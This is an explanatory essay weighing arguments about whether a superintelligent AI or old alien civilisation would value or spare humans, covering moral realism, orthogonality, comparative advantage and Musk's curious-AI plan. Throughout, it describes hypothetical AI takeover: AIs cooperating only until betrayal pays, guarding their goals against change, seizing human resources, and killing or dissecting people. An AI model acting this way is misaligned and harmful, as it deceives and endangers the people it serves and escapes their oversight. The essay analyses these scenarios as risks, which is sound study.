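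There is better evidence that arguing for a position produces belief in it. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied international debating competitions that assign speakers to a side at random, so any difference in belief between the two sides must have come from having to argue for them. Debaters moved towards their assigned side, both in their confidence that it was right and in their beliefs about relevant facts. The effects were smaller than in laboratory studies, but they persisted after an hour of hearing the other side, and a tenfold increase in the reward for accuracy did not remove them. People who defend a view of AI, whether hopeful or gloomy, may therefore become surer of it by defending it. The claim that this tendency evolved because of tribal politics remains a conjecture, and people could equally have learned the habit by arguing.

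Roko also asked whether there was a good way to overcome a bias that one already knows about. Krueger and Clement's results for false consensus are discouraging. They warned some students that people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them and asked them to take this into account, showed others the true figure after each estimate, and did both for a third group. Neither the warning nor the feedback reduced the bias. A majority of students in every group showed it, including 71% of those who received both.

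Paying people to be accurate did not help in the first three experiments by Engelmann and colleagues either. Participants with more money at stake took longer and said they concentrated harder, but were no more accurate and no less wishful. In the fourth experiment, participants had up to 40 seconds to decide whether a display of 100 dots had more red or blue ones, which was long enough to do some counting. Higher pay did reduce wishful thinking there, among the participants who put in more effort and became more accurate.

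## Would a more intelligent mind or an older civilisation have kinder values?

People who expect a powerful alien or AI to be kind usually offer reasons, which could be good even if wishful thinking led people to them. The most ambitious reasons are that great age, intelligence or complexity would lead a mind to care about roughly what humans care about.

### Must old civilisations be peaceful?

The American astronomer Carl Sagan thought humanity had little to fear from alien visitors. In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994) he described the distances between the stars as a quarantine that ends only for beings with enough self-knowledge and judgement to have made the crossing safely. Other writers on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence have argued similarly that a civilisation able to travel between stars controls enough energy to wreck its own planet, and will sooner or later do so if it is aggressive.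 On this argument, peaceful civilisations are the ones that last, and so the ones we are most likely to meet.

This argument relies on selection rather than just attributing human niceness to aliens, but it has a similar weakness to Wynne-Edwards's argument about restrained predators. Wade's selection for small beetle populations favoured cannibalism because any trait that kept numbers down would do. Similarly, peacefulness is only one way for a civilisation to avoid destroying itself. It might also survive because one faction had killed all the others, or because it had spread to so many planets that no war could reach them all, and neither history would make it gentle with strangers.

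In a 2010 television series, the physicist Stephen Hawking suggested that an alien visit might go as badly for humans as Columbus's landing did for Native Americans, and he imagined nomads who had used up their home planet. Jill Tarter, an astronomer at the SETI Institute, replied in 2012 that beings able to reach Earth would have no need of slaves, food or another planet, and would come only to explore. She is probably right that they would not need Earth, but an agent can still have a use for things it does not need. A paperclip maximiser, for example, could always use more metal to make more paperclips.

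Hawking's forecast of conquerors like Columbus is no safer than Sagan's forecast of wise elders, because both model aliens on humans. In his 2008 essay *Humans in Funny Suits*, Yudkowsky complains that fictional aliens nearly always have human minds behind their strange faces. Every mind that people have dealt with so far has been human, so they mistake human emotions for features of minds in general.

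His novella *Three Worlds Collide* (2009) imagines two alien species that have survived long enough to travel between stars. One cooperates readily with strangers and regards eating most of its own children as the highest good. The other hates suffering so much that it proposes to remove pain from humanity, whether or not humans agree. The story is fiction and proves nothing about real aliens, but it illustrates how a peaceful species could still have values very different from ours.

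Sagan's argument also has to hold almost without exception. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) calculates that self-replicating probes spreading at a tenth of the speed of light would fill half the universe by now if only one galaxy in 240,000, or about one star in 24 quadrillion, had launched any. If the probes could have started 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang instead of 7.3 billion, one star in 100 quadrillion would be enough. Civilisations that expand need not all be hostile, but they are much more likely to reach us than those that stay at home, so a few aggressive exceptions could matter more than many peaceful neighbours. No aggressive civilisation has reached us yet, which may mean that such civilisations do destroy themselves, or only that civilisations are rare.

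Even if Sagan was right about aliens, his argument would not cover an AI built on Earth, which would be a few years old and would have survived nothing. Such an AI might also not need allies. In a comment on Joe Carlsmith's *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), Steven Byrnes points out that a human who wants allies has to be cooperative or charming, or share the gains, whereas an AI could make more copies of itself. He adds that very few humans act sincerely for years and then betray their allies as soon as circumstances change, and that we cannot count on AI being the same. He offers these as reasons cooperation might be temporary, but takes no firm position on whether it will be.

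Soares is a pessimist about AI but fairly hopeful about aliens. In a 2022 essay, *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient*, he wrote that aliens who had built a superintelligence that served them would probably use the universe to create something humans could value, though less valuable than what humans would create for themselves. He expected an AI that did not share its makers' values to create something close to worthless. He guessed that most alien species manage to build AI that shares their values, but admitted that he had little argument for this beyond a sense that the problem is hard but not that hard. Friendly aliens would be too far away to make up for a failure here. Soares estimated that the stars within about 250 million light years of Earth would still be used for the goals of humanity's AI, whatever those were.

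Soares at least bases his hope on where aliens' values come from rather than on how old their civilisation is. Natural selection shaped aliens as it shaped us, and may have left them with some of the same concerns. But humans are the only known example of an evolved species that builds technology, so a critic could accuse Soares of anthropomorphic optimism too.

### Would a superintelligence discover right and wrong?

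Some people also hope that intelligence itself leads to goodness. People have made moral progress, for example on slavery, partly by thinking. A mind that could think far better should make far more progress, and it would stop killing everyone to make paperclips once it worked out that this was wrong.

Greater intelligence would lead a machine to kinder values only if there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone wants, a view philosophers call moral realism. The machine must also be able to discover these facts, and discovering them must change what it does, whatever it wanted before. Finally, the facts must favour keeping humans alive. People who argue that intelligence leads to kindness tend to defend moral realism and say much less about the other conditions.

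Yudkowsky rejects moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges something to be right is thereby moved, at least a little, to do it. When he asked the economist Bryan Caplan which parts of the case for AI danger Caplan denied, he included the statement "moral internalism is false" in his summary of the orthogonality thesis. Caplan (2016) replied that he agreed AIs were not "automatically nice", but found the other statements too full of jargon to be sure of. Caplan has long defended the existence of objective moral facts, so a person can be a moral realist without expecting machines to be kind.

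An intelligent machine can learn that an act is morally right without being motivated to do it. Suppose someone has told a paperclip-making AI a hundred billion things, and nearly all of them have turned out to be true. This person now says it would be good to stop making paperclips. A believer in moral motivation might expect any intelligent machine to believe such a reliable source and stop. But what the machine does depends on what it takes "good" to mean. It has a reason to stop if "good" means "likely to lead to more paperclips in the end". If the word means "morally right", the new information makes no difference unless the machine also cares about morality.

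Comparisons between humans can't show what intelligence would do in a mind without affection, shame or pity. Clever people seem to behave better than others, but even if they do, they have the same capacity for these feelings as everybody else, so their intelligence can draw on them.

Yudkowsky gives a more general reason for doubt in his June 2008 essay *No Universally Compelling Arguments*. A mind is a physical system in which each state leads to the next. For any mind that acts on an argument, one could in principle build another that hears the same argument and does the opposite. So no argument can persuade every possible mind. He accepts that this applies to logic too, since a mind might lack even the rule for drawing a conclusion from premises.

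A moral realist could use the comparison with logic to argue that very intelligent minds would not be indifferent to cruelty. A mind that lacked basic logic would be bad at almost everything and would never become a superintelligence, and the realist could say that indifference to cruelty is a defect of the same kind. But this argument works only if indifference makes a mind worse at other things, and it is hard to see why it would.

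Yudkowsky makes the same point in *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008), a fable about a species that cares above all about putting pebbles into heaps of the correct size, and has fought wars over which sizes are correct. The correct heaps are those with a prime number of pebbles, though the pebble-sorters have never put it that way. Some of them are sure that a sufficiently intelligent machine would build only correct heaps. Humans could identify correct heaps much better than the pebble-sorters can, but have no wish to build any. The fable illustrates well how a mind can have knowledge without motivation. However, its analogy with human morality holds only if morality is like a taste for prime numbers, which moral realists deny.

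### Can a mind reason its way to a better goal?

Petersen tries to derive ethics from the machine's own reasoning about its goals. He begins by noting that a paperclip is hard to define. It is unclear whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips so flimsy that they would snap in use. If something counts as a paperclip only when it has a real chance of holding paper together, the maximiser becomes much less threatening, because it has to leave some paper and someone to use it. Programmers can't answer every such question in advance, so Petersen concludes that a machine with any but the simplest goal will have to work out part of that goal for itself.

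This runs into a problem Petersen calls Hume's dilemma. If a machine changes its final goal for a reason, the reason must come from some standard that the old goal failed to meet, and that standard looks like the real final goal. If it changes its goal for no reason, it hasn't learned anything. Petersen answers that overall coherence can be the standard. Someone who wants to be happy and tries to work out what happiness would consist of makes a vague aim more specific by making their beliefs and desires fit together. Coherence is too abstract to count as a goal, but it rules out some goals, such as one that both demands and forbids very small paperclips.

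Petersen argues from coherence over time, using a character called Hortense whom the philosopher Sharon Street adapted from an example of Derek Parfit's. Hortense never cares about pain on a future Tuesday, though when Tuesday comes she minds pain as much as anyone. To save a little on anaesthetic, she books painful surgery for a Tuesday. She knows she will be horrified on the day and cancel, so she considers hiring thugs to carry her to the hospital, but her Tuesday self will know every detail of the plan. Petersen takes this to show that a coherent agent must be able to cooperate with its later selves. A later self with very different goals is arguably a different agent, and if the line between later selves and other agents is blurred, a coherent planner has some reason to consider other agents' goals too.

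The move from later selves to other agents is the weakest part of the argument. As long as a paperclip maximiser protects its goal, its later selves will want paperclips and humans will not, so it can easily tell them apart. Petersen himself doubts that coherence is enough to make an agent ethical, and cites Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible. His argument also depends on the goal being complicated. A machine that wanted to compute the digits of pi would have much less to work out. He is more persuasive on how settled a real machine's goal would be, since an actual AI might not know exactly what it wants, as the imaginary maximiser does.

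Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021) argued that the standard case for AI risk depends on using "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that a superintelligence would escape human control is about general intelligence, which covers everything people can think about. The claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal is about instrumental intelligence, or skill at getting whatever one wants. A machine that surpassed humans at everything would also surpass them at ethical reasoning, so it ought to notice that its goal was terrible.

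Müller and Cannon illustrate this with a superintelligence whose goal is to win at Go. Believers in AI risk readily imagine it thinking of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or of killing everyone to improve its chances, but they do not imagine it thinking that killing everyone would be bad. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to suppose that its thinking would stop short of that.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goal, but argues that it would judge the alternatives by the goal it already has. If a paperclip maximiser considers devoting itself to preserving ecosystems instead, it still wants paperclips while it decides, so it will ask which choice would lead to more of them. The answer will nearly always be to keep its present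 goal.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent paperclip maximiser could not see that ecosystems mattered more than paperclips. Häggström replied that a machine that did this would never have been a paperclip maximiser, because its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. His reply is true by definition. It describes how a paperclip maximiser would behave, but doesn't show whether anyone will build one or whether AI systems will instead have goals they can reconsider. Häggström says that it is an open question how often a superintelligence would reflect on its final goals, and that the answer may depend on its design.

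He does describe a case in which the maximiser would change its goal. A stronger AI that can read its code orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If it refuses, the stronger AI will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If it agrees, the stronger AI will create and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. Under either of the two classical theories of rational choice, agreeing leads to more paperclips, so the maximiser rewrites its goal without having learned anything about ethics.

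In discussing the Go machine, Häggström distinguishes being able to consider a claim from being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but it is too intelligent to believe that it is. It can also consider whether killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. If "negative utility" means fewer games won, and the killings would not affect the number of wins, the claim is false.

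A moral realist will object that this defines the words by the machine's goal. Häggström anticipates the objection and considers meanings that do not depend on that goal, such as more violations of the Ten Commandments, or less pleasure and more suffering in total. The Go machine could well agree that killing everyone would violate the commandments, but this would bring it no closer to winning at Go, and so far it has no other reason to act.

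Moral truth might also turn out to be bad for humans. If what matters is total pleasure minus suffering, a machine that discovered this and acted on it might replace humanity with beings that get more pleasure out of the same matter and energy. People who put their hopes in moral discovery seldom consider that the discovery might be unwelcome. The charge of anthropomorphic optimism seems fair here, because these people assume that a much wiser mind would agree with them on what they care about most.

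### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky was once this kind of optimist. In the late 1990s he expected a superintelligence to discover what was truly right and then do it, and he wanted somebody to build one as soon as possible. He reasoned that nothing would be lost if it turned out that nothing was truly right.

He described the change in a series of autobiographical posts in 2008. It began around 2000, when he took what seemed a minor precaution and started planning for the possibility that there was no moral truth for the AI to find. He then had to say what he wanted the machine to do and how its design would make it do that. As he worked on those questions, he needed the original hope less and less. By 2001, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, he was treating benevolence as something designers had to build in, and analysing how an AI's psychology would probably differ from a human's.

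He gave up the older view slowly and, by his own account, resisted at each step. He took a few more years to think of a superintelligence as an optimiser in the way that natural selection is one, with no inner judge that might overrule its goal. His change of mind is not evidence that his later view is correct, since intelligent people change their minds in both directions. But his optimism weakened when he tried to write down a design. He had to ask what would cause the machine to act well, and he could not work out what to build from the answer "it would be intelligent".

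### Are goals that every agent shares objective values?

Roko, a mathematics student at Cambridge, argued in his comments on *Anthropomorphic Optimism* that if some values were implicit in the structure of the universe, a significant fraction of possible minds would come close to them. He did not expect these values to look very human, and thought that sex, romance and child-rearing would probably be missing. His candidates were the convergent instrumental goals, which he called universal instrumental values. They overlap with the "basic AI drives" that the computer scientist Steve Omohundro described in the same year.

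This would appeal to someone worried about anthropomorphism because it starts from what agents in general have reason to do and leaves out human tastes. Tom McCabe, another commenter, had once been attracted to pure libertarianism for a similar reason. He thought an objective morality could hardly mention chocolate, which exists only on Earth, but might well mention liberty. He later decided that the mathematics of goals does favour certain actions, but unfriendly ones, such as turning the universe into computers to solve a single mathematical problem.

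In an exchange quoted in the comments on Yudkowsky's reply, a reader named Carl put the main objection to Roko. Suppose one agent wants as much suffering as possible and another wants as much pleasure as possible. Each would want agents of its own kind to have knowledge and power, and the other kind to have none. Roko answered that he had instead meant that each agent, considered in isolation, will have the same idea of the right thing to do as every other agent.

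Agents can agree in this sense and still be at war. In a joke told by Immanuel Kant, King Francis I of France says that he and his brother Charles want the same thing, meaning that both want Milan. Yudkowsky's paperclip and cheesecake maximisers agree in the same way, because both want the same resources.

A commenter called Marcello took the objection further. Destroying all agents with different goals would help with almost any goal, so by Roko's method it should count as a universal value, although most people think it wrong to kill even their political enemies. Marcello was willing to bet that anthropomorphic optimism had kept Roko from considering it. Another commenter replied that animals rarely try to destroy all their rivals, because it would take too much effort. That is a good point about how agents behave, but it makes the safety of the weak depend on how hard they are to kill,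 and a superintelligence might find humans easy to kill.

Yudkowsky replied in *Invisible Frameworks*, published on 22 August 2008. It used the example of driving a car, which helps people reach many destinations but gives nobody a reason to drive around aimlessly. One reader commented that Yudkowsky had settled the matter years before with a sentence in *Creating Friendly AI*, which said that a widely shared subgoal has no "magical powers" in any particular goal system. *Invisible Frameworks* added that people use standards they already have whenever they consider changing their morals. By that reasoning, Roko's attraction to values that many agents share was one of his own values, and a paperclip maximiser need not share it.

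Roko was more cautious than his critics assumed. He wrote that it would be far too dangerous to base an AI's goals on brand-new philosophical ideas, including the ones he liked to think about, and that designers should concentrate on giving it the values people already have.

### Would a complex mind make something worth having?

In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, a reader called Slimepriestess complains that paperclips are so dull that they may make an alien mind look worse than it would be. Many people enjoy art they don't fully understand, and can admire a stamp collection without wanting to collect stamps. Mozart might have found modern electronic music incomprehensible and still have recognised its maker as a fellow musician. Slimepriestess groups paperclips with tyres and bank statements as "a sort of anti-art". Slimepriestess thinks that novelty is part of being an agent, so an AI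 that made things it found wonderful would probably make something in which humans could see a little of their own values.

Soares argues against this kind of hope in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023). By cosmopolitan values he means caring that all sorts of beings, however strange, get to live good lives by their own standards. He holds these values himself, but says they are as human as a liking for vanilla ice cream. In one of his parables, humans greet the drones of an alien Ant Queen as fellow sentient beings. The drones reply that they would like to kill the humans and take their resources, but will trade because the humans are too strong. When the humans ask whether all sentient beings respect one another, the drones tell them that this is a human notion.

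A second parable appears, lightly edited, in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, another online supplement to Soares and Yudkowsky's book. An engineer training an AI says that its values will surely be complex, and that this is good news because he values complexity. The AI then becomes superintelligent, burns every human for fuel and spreads to other stars, where it kills young alien civilisations. It fills galaxy after galaxy with puppet shows that satisfy drives it picked up in training. No two puppets speak the same lines, so the shows are complex in the technical sense. Nobody is watching them, and the AI, which had no feelings, has long since taken itself apart.

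The parable shows that complexity alone does not make something valuable. A page of random digits is complex, but few people would want to read it. But Soares stipulates that nobody in his future feels anything, whereas Slimepriestess was imagining an AI that found its work wonderful. In the same supplement, Soares and Yudkowsky say only that a superintelligence would not necessarily be conscious. They add that even a conscious one would be unlikely to want a universe full of flourishing minds, because most possible minds do not hold cosmopolitan values. However, as with the orthogonality thesis, we can't infer which minds training will produce from the number of possible minds.

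The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thought Soares had misunderstood the people he was arguing with, such as the computer scientist Richard Sutton and the economist Robin Hanson. In his summary, their view rests on symmetry. Humans and AI systems will probably want different things, and from a human point of view it would be better if humans got their way. But humans should not do whatever it takes to ensure that, or keep AI systems in slavery for ever, because they would not want AI systems to treat them that way if the positions were reversed. People today have also benefited from earlier changes in values that their ancestors would sometimes have preferred to avoid.

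On this view, the paperclip example makes people less sympathetic to AI only because a universe of paperclips is so sterile. If the AI instead wanted something bizarre and meaningless to humans, but its desire came from the same kind of messy selection process that produced human desires, people could easily imagine being in its place. The argument does not require the AI to have cosmopolitan values, so Soares cannot refute it by pointing out that those values are human.

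Soares replied that he had written the puppet shows for exactly this case, to illustrate that a complicated and alien goal could be just as bleak as paperclips. Christiano answered that the parable is persuasive because it makes the AI's values sound silly and simple, and has the AI kill everyone along the way. He granted that the symmetry argument is much more convincing to someone who already thinks AI training resembles the processes that shaped human values, but complained that Soares had not really discussed whether it does. Christiano also said he had asked Sutton about the comparison, and that Sutton agreed it would be better, other things being equal, to hand the future to human minds running on computers than to AI.

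Radically alien futures are difficult to judge because a future can look meaningless to us and still be one we would have reason to want. *on seeing the difference between profound and meaningless radically alien futures* describes a hypothetical future in which humans have spent a million years growing into beings the size of galaxies. To someone alive today, a video of their world would probably look as incomprehensible and empty as one of a world of alien AIs.

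Wei Dai, another commenter on Carlsmith's essay, argues for caution given this kind of uncertainty. Humanity can always share the universe with AIs later, once it understands ethics better, but giving most of it away now may prove a terrible mistake. Carlsmith accepts that this matters, but points out that the same reasoning would allow a few programmers to keep power from the rest of humanity until they had finished thinking. Wei Dai replies that the cases differ, because taking power away from people invites conflict and small groups have a poor record of solving moral questions by themselves.

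Whether such a world would have value is a separate question from whether humans would live to see it. The supplement quotes Sutton asking whether it would be so bad if AIs took over and killed everyone, since humans have succeeded other species too. It also quotes a newspaper's account of an argument between Elon Musk and Google co-founder Larry Page, in which Page said that many kinds of intelligence would compete and the best would win, and called Musk a "specieist" for siding with humans. Sutton and Page thought that the future could be good without us, but neither was predicting that AI would spare anyone. Soares and Yudkowsky reply that killing everyone would be a grotesque tragedy whatever came afterwards.

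Humans might also survive in a universe that was otherwise worthless, perhaps on one protected planet while puppet shows filled the rest. A mind could also produce work that humans would admire and still be deadly to them. An AI that wanted to fill the galaxy with magnificent music would have as much use for the Sun's energy as one that wanted to fill it with paperclips.

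## Would an indifferent optimiser keep humans because they are useful or interesting?

An optimiser that doesn't care about people might still keep them, as an egg company keeps hens, if it wanted something they could supply, such as work, knowledge or novelty. For example, according to Yudkowsky and Soares, the AI pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber believed that an AI that liked simplicity would end up loving humans, because humans are so good at finding simple explanations.

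### The best-use test

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an indifferent optimiser would not keep humans merely because they are of some use. A person takes up space, contains useful atoms and needs a steady supply of energy. The optimiser would keep people only if it had no better use for that space, matter and energy.

In an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares apply this test to an AI that values symmetry, which they chose because the word sounds less appealing than "truth" or "beauty". Such an AI could get more symmetry without us, even though human bodies are roughly symmetrical and people make many wheels. It could rearrange the atoms of a human body into something more symmetrical, and replace a city with factories that make symmetrical objects faster than people do. Yudkowsky and Soares criticise the film *The Matrix* for overlooking such alternatives.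 Its machines keep humans in pods to generate heat and electricity, although there are better ways to generate both.

Suppose the AI valued a peculiar kind of symmetry, and human bodies scored higher on it than anything else the AI could build. It could clone the most symmetrical person alive and store the copies wherever that took the fewest resources. Farmers have already bred chickens with breasts so large that some cannot walk. So anyone who argues that people are useful also has to explain why the optimiser would want the people now alive, and why it would leave them healthy and free.

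Usefulness could protect people for as long as an indifferent optimiser had no better way to get what they provide. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares writes that people have not taken cows apart for materials largely because nobody can yet turn the materials into something more useful than a cow. Companies are trying to grow meat without the animals, and he thinks the number of cows might collapse if they succeed. Similarly, an AI without good robots might have no better way to mend a power line than to pay an electrician.

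### Trade with a stronger partner

Economists have a well-known reason to think humans might always be useful to a superintelligence. Comparative advantage, a result usually credited to David Ricardo, is that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. According to this argument, a superintelligence would be better than humans at everything but would still gain by trading with them.

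In a 2024 essay, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky accepts the theorem and works through an example in which two countries each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| Hours of work needed | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| To make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| To make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| To get 30 of each, without trade | 26 | 50 |
| To get 30 of each, with trade | 25 | 45 |

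Freedonia is faster at making both hot dogs and buns, but its lead is larger in buns. In the time it takes to make one hot dog, Freedonia could make two and a quarter buns, while Sylvania could make only one and a half. Sylvania therefore gives up fewer buns for each hot dog it makes. If Freedonia makes all 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes the other 45 hot dogs, and Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia saves an hour and Sylvania saves five.

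The table leaves out what the Sylvanians need to stay alive, including land. The theorem assumes they will keep living on their land whatever Freedonia decides. Suppose that seizing the land took Freedonia no time, and that using it cut Freedonia's own work by six hours. Freedonia would then need 20 hours without the Sylvanians, and 25 if it left them alone and traded.

At this exchange rate, trade saves Freedonia one hour, so seizing the land is the better choice only if the land would save it more than that. Freedonia could also demand better terms. If Sylvania gave 20 hot dogs for the 30 buns, it would be no worse off than without trade, and Freedonia would save four hours. If the land would save Freedonia more than four hours, then seizing it is better for Freedonia than any trade Sylvania would freely choose. The Sylvanians might also offer tribute by working longer for the same meals.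 But people can work only so many hours, and an arrangement in which they hand over everything beyond their bare upkeep is closer to slavery than to trade.

In general, an indifferent optimiser does better by trading only while

G > R − S

where G is what it gains from trade, R is what the other party's resources would yield in its own hands, and S is what it would cost to seize them. Better technology raises R, because the optimiser can do more with the same land and energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts. Once 100 watts will power a machine that does more for the optimiser than a person can, the person's food is worth more to it as fuel. Better weapons and better planning also reduce S. Meanwhile there is a limit to how much G can grow, since a person can do only so much in a day.

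Yudkowsky's historical examples fit this inequality. Ricardo's theorem still held when cars arrived, but owners sent horses to the glue factory because a horse's work no longer paid for its hay. European settlers could have traded peacefully with Native Americans and left them their land, but they often took it instead. Yudkowsky's explanation is that the land could be worth more to the settlers than the labour of the people living on it. Horses are an imperfect comparison because they never owned their hay or chose their jobs. Native Americans are a closer one because they owned property and traded.

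Humans might not earn much even from a product that an AI wanted. Yudkowsky compares paying for Earth's sunlight to trying to get $77 from the billionaire Bernard Arnault by selling him an Oreo. Even if the cookie were worth $77 to Arnault, he would not pay that much if he could get one for less elsewhere. A superintelligence could likewise make the product itself instead of buying it from humans. Soares adds that an AI able to rearrange a person's atoms into a better trading partner would do so, or would build a drone that needed no payment.

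### Could law and dependence protect people?

Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind an AI that can already do everything without help. The first very capable AI systems may still need people to mine metals, run power stations and repair chip factories. An AI in that position that killed those people in its first year would lose the machinery it runs on, so S in the inequality would be enormous. If this stage lasted for decades, people and AI systems might develop contracts, courts and habits of cooperation that outlived the original need for them.

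Property law also protects people who are no use to anyone. A pensioner who will never work again keeps her house, though a stronger neighbour could make good use of it, because other people would punish the theft. AI systems that owned things might want a similar rule among themselves, and some of them might worry that taking human property would make their own less secure. Scott Alexander, an American blogger, thinks there may be a future in which many AIs have different owners and goals, and governments can still defend their territory and enforce their laws much as they do now.

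This is a better argument than the one from comparative advantage, because it explains why S might stay high after human labour had lost its value. But the law protects humans only while somebody able to enforce it wants to do so for them. AI systems could respect one another's property but not ours, much as European powers kept property law among themselves while taking other people's land. AI systems may not depend on humans for long either. Elon Musk is developing humanoid robots that he hopes will build more robots, and once robots can also run the mines and chip factories, an AI will no longer need people for that work.

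Rivalry between AI systems could also harm humans. In a comment on Soares's essay, Paul Christiano argues that an AI at war with other AIs might seize human resources to get ahead by a few days, because a small lead could eventually bring it a much larger share of everything. He considers this the most likely way for humanity to die out after an AI takeover. Soares doesn't expect long struggles over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive lead. If he is right, the transition may be too short for law or AI's dependence on humans to protect anyone.

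Soares also thinks that keeping humans would be risky, as well as using food and land. People who have built one superintelligence might build another, which could be a real threat to the first. He expects killing humans to be easier than watching them forever. Another commenter disagrees, arguing that a society of AIs could assign several superintelligent police officers to every human for little more than the resources needed to feed them. That seems right for an AI that is already secure, but policing humans would make them less dangerous without giving the AI any reason to want them.

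### Musk's curious machine

Musk has made the best-known argument that an AI would keep humans because it found them interesting. When he introduced his company xAI in an audio discussion on Twitter in July 2023, he said the safest AI would probably be one that was as curious and truth-seeking as possible, because to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity" (Fortune, 2023). He added that all the planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined were probably less interesting. According to the transcript on Readwise, he said he loves Mars but finds it much less interesting than Earth with humans on it. In another conversation that month, reported by NBC San Diego, he said he preferred this approach to programming morality into an AI, which would mean deciding whose morality to use.

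He defended the idea at greater length in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. xAI's mission is to understand the universe, and Musk argued that everything else follows from it. He reasoned that an AI must exist and be curious to understand the universe, so it will want intelligence to last and spread. In his view, it will also be curious about what becomes of humanity, so it will want humanity to continue.

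Patel objected that humans are also trying to understand the universe, but are not helping chimpanzees to expand. Musk replied that people could have exterminated chimpanzees and had instead set up protected areas for them. Patel then asked whether humans were "really the most interesting collection of atoms". When Musk said that they were at least more interesting than rocks, Patel pointed out that an AI could turn humans into something more interesting still. Patel was applying the best-use test. Musk's comparison shows only that humans are more interesting than rocks, but the AI would be choosing among everything it could make.

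Musk told Patel that humans would be a tiny share of all intelligence and could not expect to control anything vastly smarter than themselves, and that his theory was about probabilities. Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, credits Musk for admitting that humans would lose control, but complains that he no longer seems very concerned about whether they survive, as long as the AIs are conscious and intelligent.

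### What a curious machine might do to people

Alexander had replied to the 2023 version within days, in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). He observes that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but that this curiosity seldom benefits the flies. He adds that an AI might find human suffering more interesting than human happiness, or might find both interesting and make half of humanity miserable as a control group. Scientists have sometimes kept colonies of contented rats to see what would happen, but once they found out, they went back to experiments such as measuring how long a rat will swim before it drowns.

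Alexander also doubts that anyone who wanted to understand humans would leave human society as it is. It might be quicker to dissect a few thousand people and run simulations based on the results. The simulated people could be very crude, like the citizens in the computer game *SimCity*, who have little more than preferences about traffic. After a thousand years of studying humans, an AI might prefer to replace them with intelligent lizards. Alexander predicts that the AI would scan everyone, destroy the originals, simulate whatever it wanted to know about and then take the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator.

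He suspects that what interests a machine could also differ from what interests us in ways that nobody noticed during its training. If it measured interest by complexity, it might prefer random noise to people. If it wanted to know the position of every atom in the solar system, it could get perfect knowledge by emptying the solar system. If it were curious only about things that already exist, it might forbid people to have children, because children would not interest it and would complicate what it was studying.

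A machine that wanted to collect truths wouldn't need people either, since arithmetic alone has endless true statements. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even if it preferred the sort of truths that people tend to express, keeping people and listening to them would be an inefficient way to get more. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, another of their supplements, they also question whether a superintelligence would feel anything like curiosity. A chess program wins without the determination a human player may need, and an AI could similarly investigate the world without curiosity, because knowledge was useful to it. Such an AI would stop studying humans once it had nothing more to gain from them.

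It is also uncertain whether anyone can make an AI value truth. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, Yudkowsky and Soares recall that xAI told its model Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. Grok then called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Patel raised a related doubt with Musk, pointing out that scientists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union were good at discovering truths about physics, but that did not make it safe to give their governments more power.

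### Is there room for one dull planet?

Musk's best answer to Patel was about variety. An AI that wiped out humanity would gain only enough material for a few more robots or solar panels, he said, and the robots would be much like the ones it already had. It would lose all the information humanity contains and would never find out how humanity might have developed.

This answer relies on a real difference between wanting to learn and wanting paperclips. A paperclip maximiser values the billionth planet of paperclips as much as the first. A curious machine would probably learn less from each additional planet of a kind it had already studied. If it controlled a million planets, it would have reason to keep humans on one of them as long as they were more interesting than the least interesting of its other projects. Matter is plentiful in space, so that might be a fairly low standard.

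The AI might also find humanity hard to replace. It could invent other civilisations, but none of them would be evidence of how intelligence arose on Earth. In 2023 Musk said it was wise to assume that consciousness is extremely rare, since he had seen no sign of aliens. He estimated that the Sun's growing heat could make Earth uninhabitable in as little as 500 million years. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, so consciousness might never have appeared here if it had taken 10% longer. The AI would have no second example to study if it destroyed humanity and later thought of a question that only humanity could answer.

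Patel replied that an AI could make a million different kinds of robot, so it would not have to choose between humans and endless copies of one machine. He allowed that it might keep the humans as well. A critic could add that the AI might save most of the information by scanning every brain, book and genome before it destroyed the originals. A scan could not capture what people would do next. To learn that, the AI would need either real people or a very good simulation of them, and nobody knows which would take fewer resources.

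There is a reasonable case that a machine that valued variety and was curious about Earth's actual history would keep some humans for some time. The case is much weaker for most other goals. A machine that wanted paperclips, for example, would keep humans only if studying them led to more paperclips than it could make with the resources needed to keep them. Even the curious machine would have no reason to look after the people it kept. A naturalist who wants to learn how gazelles live in the wild does not cure their diseases or chase off the lions, and an AI that wanted to see how humanity developed by itself might watch a plague or a war without intervening.

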